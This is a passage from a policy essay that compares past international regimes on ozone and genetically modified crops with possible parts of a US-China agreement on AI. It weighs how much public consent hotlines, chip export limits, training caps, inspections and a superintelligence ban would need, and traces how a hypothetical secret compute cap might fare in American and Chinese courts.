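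The protocol was weak at first, since halving the use of gases that stay in the air for decades would still have let chlorine build up. But if its members cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind those who voted against them. Legislatures consented to this procedure when they ratified the protocol, so they don't have to approve each change. In practice, members have reached agreement without a vote. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use and set up a fund to help poorer countries, which had more time to comply. India and China then joined. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries another reason to join. By 2009 every UN member had ratified it.

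Compliance was good but sometimes needed enforcement. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s because owners of old car air conditioners still wanted them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down. The later extension of the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that warm the climate, was more divisive in America, where the Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

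### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the European case, by contrast, public opposition made the controls stricter. In 1990 the European Community adopted a common system, unknown to most voters, for approving genetically modified organisms, including plants. A company applied to one member state, whose experts assessed the crop. If other governments objected, the decision went to a committee of national officials and then to ministers.

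Companies, many scientists and the European Commission wanted modified crops. Farmers could gain from plants that resisted insects or weedkiller, but shoppers had less to gain. One exception was a tomato purée that two British supermarkets began selling in February 1996. It was labelled as made from modified tomatoes, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well at first. So people could accept modified food when they could see what it was and had a reason to buy it.

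Later that year American soybeans arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Soya is an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers could no longer easily tell what they were eating. In January 1997 the Commission approved a modified maize that most member governments opposed. It could do so because ministers could reject the maize only unanimously, and France was in favour. The approval followed the rules, but it meant that officials overruled most of the governments that voters could hold responsible.

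It also came at a bad time for experts. For years the British government had told people that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe. In March 1996 it announced that ten people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from such cattle. The two subjects were scientifically unrelated, but both involved officials telling people that a food was safe.

In 1998 the American company Monsanto spent about £1 million on advertisements in Britain explaining the benefits of genetically modified crops. Greenpeace later obtained an internal report by the company's pollster that described a continuing collapse in public support. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society found his experiments badly flawed, but supermarkets soon competed to remove modified ingredients from their own brands.

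The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Parliaments never passed a law to stop approvals, and the EU later denied having a general moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 its panel found that a moratorium had existed and had caused undue delay, and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

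By then the EU had stricter rules and a new food safety authority, and it had begun approving products again. Neither the new institutions nor the ruling restored public support. In a 2010 survey for the Commission, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. In 2015 a new law let member states ban cultivation on their own territory for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries and four regions of two others used it in the first round. European farmers now grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

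Europeans gave up little by rejecting these crops. Their farmers still import large amounts of modified soya to feed animals, and the meat and milk from those animals need no GM label. A ban on the imported soya would have raised the price of meat and tested how firmly people opposed the technology.

### The EU's 2026 law

The EU has relaxed its rules for some newer methods, such as precise edits to a plant's own genes. The European Parliament adopted the law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promotes the new plants as more resistant to pests and a changing climate.

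The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that the law creates two categories of plants. Plants with a few changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will count as ordinary plants once officials have checked them. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the old rules, including labels, safety assessments and national bans on growing them. At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide cannot qualify for the first category. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

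For plants in the lighter category, the seed bag will carry a label, but the food won't. Food from genetically modified crops was also sold unlabelled in 1996. Organic farming groups object that shoppers won't be able to choose, and they fear that patents will give a few companies control over seeds. If shoppers accept the new foods, opposition in the 1990s may have had more to do with mad cow disease and the crops on offer than with genetic modification itself. If they object once they find out, officials will have repeated a serious mistake by not requiring labels on the food.

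### How the cases compare

| | Atomic energy | Test ban | Ozone layer | Modified crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the regime | Scientists and some American officials | Protesters and scientists, then Kennedy and Khrushchev | Scientists and environmental groups, later American industry | Companies and the Commission wanted approvals; campaigners wanted stricter controls |
| Cost to ordinary people | Almost none | Almost none | Small, and visible in the shops | Few benefits from the crops, and little loss from rejecting them |
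| Openness | Published plans and public debate | Private talks, then a public treaty and vote | Diplomatic talks on a well-known danger | Little-known procedure and unlabelled ingredients |
| How opinion moved | For talks throughout, but increasingly against trusting Moscow | Already favourable, and stronger after Kennedy's campaign | Shoppers acted years before the treaty | From little attention to strong opposition |
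| What mainly decided the outcome | Soviet and American security interests | Both leaders' interests, and a ban that needed no inspectors | National interest, substitutes and industry's change of position | Shoppers, supermarkets and governments that blocked approvals |

Public support was not enough to start a regime. Americans favoured atomic talks in 1946 and a test ban in 1957, but neither produced an agreement at the time. Graham argues that public opinion starts to override powerful opponents inside the government at about 60 per cent support, and that 70 per cent or more makes the political system act. The American cases fit this fairly well if "the political system" means the American government, since public support in one country cannot make another government sign.

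A regime also did not always need public support to begin. The European approval system and the supplier clubs both started with little public attention. The European system ran into trouble once it depended on millions of shoppers, who could defeat it by choosing another product. The test ban required nothing of ordinary people after 1963, so it could survive their loss of interest. The Montreal Protocol required them to change products, but most found the new ones just as good.

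The best explanation is therefore that governments' interests decide whether an international regime begins, and that it lasts if the people who have to carry it out go along with it, even without enthusiasm. Easy detection also helped the test ban, which could work without inspectors, while the atomic plan depended on access that Stalin would not give. CFCs were easier to control because they had only a few large producers.

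Openness by itself does not explain the results. The atomic plan was the most publicly debated of the four and failed, while the test ban was negotiated in private by a few people and succeeded. But the test ban's secrecy ended when the text was ready, whereas European shoppers often could not tell when an approved product was in their own kitchen. This supports negotiating in private more than keeping the resulting arrangement quiet. A small cost to the public cannot explain the differences either, because ordinary people paid little in all four cases. For the same reason, the cases provide almost no evidence about whether people would support a regime that made them noticeably poorer.

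### What four chosen cases cannot prove

Two of these attempts did roughly what their supporters wanted and two did not. With so few cases, it is easy to find a feature that separates the successes from the failures. A feature that has nothing to do with success, and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, has a 1 in 8 chance of separating them perfectly. With ten independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74 per cent.

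The cases are also famous and were chosen because they contrast. A plan that officials dropped after a bad poll would leave little trace, so these cases may understate how much opinion matters at the start. Much of the evidence also comes from American polls, which used different questions in different decades.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat their detailed history as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They therefore put more weight on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions than on the final failure. They also list differences between AI and early nuclear technology. States controlled nuclear work in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and already sell it around the world. People had also seen photographs of Hiroshima before anyone voted on Baruch's plan.

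## Which parts of an AI agreement could go ahead without the public

The parts of an AI agreement may need different amounts of public support. An agreement might well include both a hotline between two governments, which needs only a few officials, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would have to last through many elections. By December 2026, governments and companies had started on some of the easier parts, mostly without a vote.

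### What governments and companies had started

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow development alone. The letter was public, but it represented only people who work at AI companies.

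In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Congress did not vote on it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

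The United States and China held their first AI dialogue that month, during trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue afterwards. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next exchange, but it is unclear whether that exchange took place. A Chinese vice-premier and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead these talks behind closed doors.

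Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the two leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. In its summary, China said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American and Chinese publics therefore heard different accounts of the meeting and have no text to compare them with.

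The United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Any member state could take part. CeSIA counted 1,534 written submissions, hardly any of which discussed extinction. The dialogue was the most inclusive of these initiatives, but it has no binding authority.

Sanders and Casar's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence is the only one of the initiatives that asks a legislature for a binding decision. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

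### An agreement in seven parts

Published drafts are much stricter than anything the two governments have discussed. The draft treaty on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Finke considers a five-year cap that the NATO countries and China would adopt. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

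A member could leave Finke's agreement after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to respond before it could finish the data centre to run them.

The table divides such an agreement into seven parts. The third column refers to US law.

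| Part | Who bears the cost | Whose approval the law requires | Could it stay hidden? | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | A few officials | The president's | Yes | Officials who answer, and companies that tell them about accidents |
| Shared test results | Companies that give up confidential findings | The companies', unless Congress makes them share | From satellites and markets, but not from the testers | Companies and government testers |
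| Chip export limits and tracking | Chipmakers and foreign buyers | The Commerce Department's for exports; probably Congress's for tracking chips at home | No, because sellers must know the rules and investors react | Chipmakers and other supplier countries |
| Reporting of large training runs | AI companies, slightly | Congress's, or the president's under a disputed reading of an old law | For a while, but company staff would know | AI companies and cloud providers |
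| Cap on training | AI companies, investors, and people who would have gained from better AI | Almost certainly Congress's | No, because staff see cancelled runs and investors see idle chips | Engineers and data-centre owners |
| On-site inspection | Data-centre owners | Congress's, plus a court's if an owner refuses | No, because staff meet the inspectors | Owners, courts and whistleblowers |
| Lasting ban on superintelligence | Everyone who would have gained from it | Two-thirds of the Senate, or both houses | No | Almost everyone able to build it, in every country |

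A hotline is the part of an agreement that officials can most easily defend setting up on their own. The United States and the Soviet Union created theirs in June 1963 with a memorandum and no Senate vote. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent described the new US-Chinese channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. The governments could hide such a channel, but they have little reason to. A bigger problem is that officials may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

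Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. Testing methods are easier to share than results, which could show a rival what a model can do. Results may also contain trade secrets, which federal officials commit a crime by disclosing without legal authority. To share those results, the government would need the companies' consent or a new law from Congress.

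Limits on chip exports need no new vote. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports, for example, that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there. The rule exempted companies headquartered in the United States and took effect three days later.

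Allied governments can still refuse to help. On a visit to Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister said export controls were his own country's decision and opposed a US bill that would tighten limits on chip-making machines, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The existing controls target China, so an agreement with China would have to direct them at other countries instead, and Beijing might want chips in return.

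Reporting is harder to classify. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president can evidently start such a rule alone, but Biden's reports went only to the US government. Members of Congress who accepted that might object strongly if the Chinese government also received them.

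### Inspectors in American buildings

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed a separate law the next year to let the convention's inspectors into private premises. If an owner refuses, the government has to get a warrant, because the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. The conditions attached to public approval weakened the inspections, but without that approval, inspectors could not have entered a factory whose owner refused.

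American export rules would also complicate AI inspections. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. A Chinese inspector who examined an American training run closely might therefore need a licence from the department that is trying to keep the technology out of China. The department could grant one, but the company's staff would see the inspector, so the visit might not stay secret.

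Governments could avoid a vote by relying on companies to invite inspectors in. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises, outside evaluators will work inside both companies without any new law. This could show whether close inspection is possible without slowing the companies' work or leaking their secrets. But a company can withdraw its invitation, and a company that intended to break a cap would be unlikely to invite inspectors at all. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised access to a foreign government.

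Whether inspections could go ahead without the public depends largely on how small a site inspectors must check. A few dozen very large data centres belong to companies that expect regulation and can afford lawyers. But monitoring under the draft treaty starts at 16 chips. American courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, but would be unlikely to extend this to every owner of 16 chips. Inspectors could start visiting the largest sites by invitation, but searching for small ones would need a law that people had been able to debate.

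### A ban without an end date

A lasting ban would place fewer daily demands on most people than inspections would on data-centre owners. But every later government would have to keep it in place, including those whose voters had heard that superintelligence could cure their diseases.

Finke examined the exit rules in eight cases, mostly arms-control and environmental treaties, and found that none listed the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The rules mainly set out how one state could leave. Some people want never to build certain kinds of AI, which implies a ban with no exit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the members consent, if the members originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

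Practice is looser in the United States, where George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by members who objected. Each presidential election would therefore give opponents of the ban another chance to end it. If each of the next eight elections had a 10 per cent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the ban would have a 43 per cent chance of lasting through all eight (0.9^8). If the risk at each election were 5 per cent, the ban's chance would rise to 66 per cent. A ban that both parties had voted for might face the lower risk, since fewer politicians could blame it on their opponents.

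Bans can also last without much public attention. Finke notes that no member has left the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme despite joining, which Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992. The convention has no inspectors, and it never had to hold back a product that companies expected to sell for billions of dollars.

A fixed limit on computing power would weaken each year because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms still improve AI under a cap. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year. After five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today (3^5 is 243). To make a ban last, its members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well, as the draft treaty does. American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, so restrictions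 on publishing research would face a constitutional challenge that limits on chips might avoid. Congress could approve in advance a procedure for lowering the limit, as legislatures did for the Montreal Protocol, but voters would then be approving restrictions before anyone knew their details.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let the restrictions end only after several changes, including the creation of a globally monitored AI project. Finke objects that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty also required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

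The question to put to voters has also become less clear. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. A voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence could think it covers the chatbot on her phone. Whoever proposes such a ban will have to define the word before the public can meaningfully consent.

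### A quiet cap reaches an American court

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents secretly agree in March 2027 that no company in either country may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. The Commerce Department orders the leading American companies by letter to respect the limit, citing export law and the danger of Chinese theft. One of them, Northfield, is halfway through a training run that would exceed the limit, and has already spent $2 billion on it.

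Northfield may obey the cap because it wants government contracts and permission to sell abroad. Its chief executive may also welcome a limit that binds rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials raised concerns. The cap could last for months without anyone testing whether it is lawful.

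If Northfield sues, it will argue that a training run inside the United States exports nothing. The government can answer that its rules count showing the technology to foreign employees as an export, but the company could take those employees off the project. Congress has exempted export decisions from much of the usual court review, so Northfield would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

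The president would then need another source of authority. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it without Congress. The deal with China would not provide that authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court held that a president could not by himself turn an international obligation into law that state courts had to follow.

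The government's best precedent is probably *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The Supreme Court upheld a presidential agreement with Iran that suspended Americans' claims against that country in American courts, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But Congress has never accepted a president's private limits on computing.

Officials might instead ask the companies to agree on the limit among themselves. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and official encouragement is a weak defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that claimed officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to keep petrol prices up. The Defense Production Act can protect some voluntary agreements made at the government's request, but the attorney general must first publish a finding, which would reveal the arrangement.

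An employee could expose the cap without a lawsuit. Northfield's engineers would know that someone had stopped a $2 billion run, and AI researchers have become more willing to speak out. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and several researchers publicly supported his warning, according to Common Dreams. Someone with Coxon's views might welcome the cap and keep quiet, but others might want it made public so that Congress could make it permanent.

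An engineer who revealed only that the run had stopped would probably commit no crime, though Northfield could fire or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. California protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but the law may not cover someone who tells a newspaper about a safety measure. If she had a security clearance and leaked a classified agreement, she could go to prison. The newspaper would be safer. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers.

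Once the story was out, members of Congress could demand the text and hold hearings. If a judge had meanwhile suspended the order, Northfield could restart its run. China would see the United States exceed the limit, which Putnam would call involuntary defection. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to respect a cap that neither can enforce. But while the deal is secret, other countries cannot hold either side to it, so breaking it does less harm to a country's reputation.

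The cap might also survive being exposed if Congress decided to support it. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international calls without warrants. In July 2008 Congress authorised much of this surveillance and protected the phone companies that had helped from lawsuits. The surveillance mostly continued during the two and a half years in between. A training cap might not survive such a delay, because one large run could produce a model that no later law could undo.

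### The same cap in China

A Chinese company would have much less chance of stopping the order. China's courts do not hear lawsuits against state acts in defence and foreign affairs. In November 2020, regulators halted a record share sale by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and the company promised to cooperate. An engineer who told a newspaper about a secret cap could be prosecuted under the state secrets law, and censors could remove the article.

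The Chinese government would still need people to comply. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, which uses many specialised computers to earn digital currency. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was still in China in January 2022, much of it apparently hidden. A few companies with very large AI data centres would be easier to watch, but a low limit would give small operators the same incentive to hide. Local officials who had paid for data centres might also help them.

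Chinese experts who advise the government could also resist. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong shortly after Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI published new warnings on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. Neither speaks for Xi, but both seem more open to the reporting parts of an agreement than to a cap.

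The same deal would create different risks for the American and Chinese presidents. An American judge could force the United States to break it, and the Chinese government would learn of it from the news. If a Chinese company broke the deal, Americans could not expect a Chinese court or newspaper to tell them. The United States would need inspectors, and the two governments could not keep the inspectors' visits secret.

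### What the four positions would accept

People who put public consent first could let officials set up a hotline and exchange testing methods, as long as the officials announced it. They would ask for a vote before Beijing received American companies' training reports, and before any cap, inspection or ban took effect. The Northfield case supports their position, because a cap passed by Congress would be much harder to defeat in court. They might reconsider if companies used a year of congressional debate over a cap to train models that exceeded it, and one of those models then caused a disaster.

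Advocates of quiet agreement would go further before seeking anyone's approval, adding chip limits and reporting requirements and using invited evaluators to prepare for inspection. If a new administration closed the hotline with China and dropped the chip rules in its first months, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting order, these advocates would have to admit that even the easiest parts needed support in Congress.

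The table supports secrecy for little more than the agreement's starting date. If two governments tried a secret regime and it leaked before preventing a single large training run, that would be reason to abandon the idea. A cap that stayed secret for several years and verifiably stopped such runs would be strong evidence against the view that public consent must come first.

Opponents of global control can accept a hotline and national chip limits, since neither gives a foreign body power over citizens, but they would reject shared caps, foreign inspectors and a permanent ban. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" while his officials were arranging the hotline and tightening chip exports. The expiry of a limited agreement such as Finke's would be the most relevant event for these opponents. If the inspectors left after five years and governments gave back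 the powers they had taken, that would be evidence against the fear that such powers never end.
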